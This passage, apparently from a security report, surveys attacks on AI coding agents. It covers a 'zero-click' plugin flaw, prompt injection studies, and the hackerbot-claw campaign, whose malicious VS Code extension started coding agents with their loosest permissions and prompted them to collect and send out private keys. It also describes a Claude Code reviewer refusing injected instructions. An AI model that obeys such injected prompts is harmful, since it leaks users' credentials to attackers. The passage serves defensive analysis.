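Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the fix, while OpenAI's described a change to verify plugin versions. It found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four companies. A study that counts only catalogued vulnerabilities would therefore miss this flaw, as it would the OpenCode flaw.

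AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to do anything once the plugin is installed. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, perhaps through a stolen account or a change of owner. AIR sells products that it says were not affected, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. Still, the fixes in two of the agents support its technical account.

### Attacks that harmed someone

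The IBM tests, the OpenAI demonstration and the reports on OpenCode, Paperclip and plugin pins all describe what researchers were able to do, and don't establish that criminals used the same flaws. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that the best-known examples of prompt injection were still mostly research demonstrations, and that no large company had yet suffered a widely known catastrophe from it. McKerchar also cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, though many of those attempts may have failed.

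Some attacks did cause harm. Attackers exploited Langflow, published an unauthorised release of Cline, and breached OpenCode's Console, a service that lets teams share access to AI models. According to Pillar Security's head of research, quoted by Poireault, the Console breach exposed access keys that users had stored in an older system. The breach was unrelated to the sign-in flaw, and stricter checks on the coding agent's tool arguments would not have protected the keys.

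Pillar Security also describes a campaign in which an automated attacker, hackerbot-claw, targeted popular GitHub projects. It compromised the automated build process of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and stole credentials for publishing software. It then published a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension searched the developer's machine for several coding agents, started any it found with the loosest permission settings, and prompted them to collect private keys and send them out.

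In another project, the attacker replaced the instructions for a Claude Code agent that reviewed proposed changes. Claude Code detected the injection and refused it within 82 seconds. Pillar Security says this was the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened, so a model's resistance can be useful even though it offers no guarantee.

The malicious extension ran on the developer's computer and chose the agents' settings itself, so a path check or command filter that it could switch off would not have been reliable protection. Keeping the keys off that machine, or in a store that required the developer's approval for each use, would have limited what the agents could collect.
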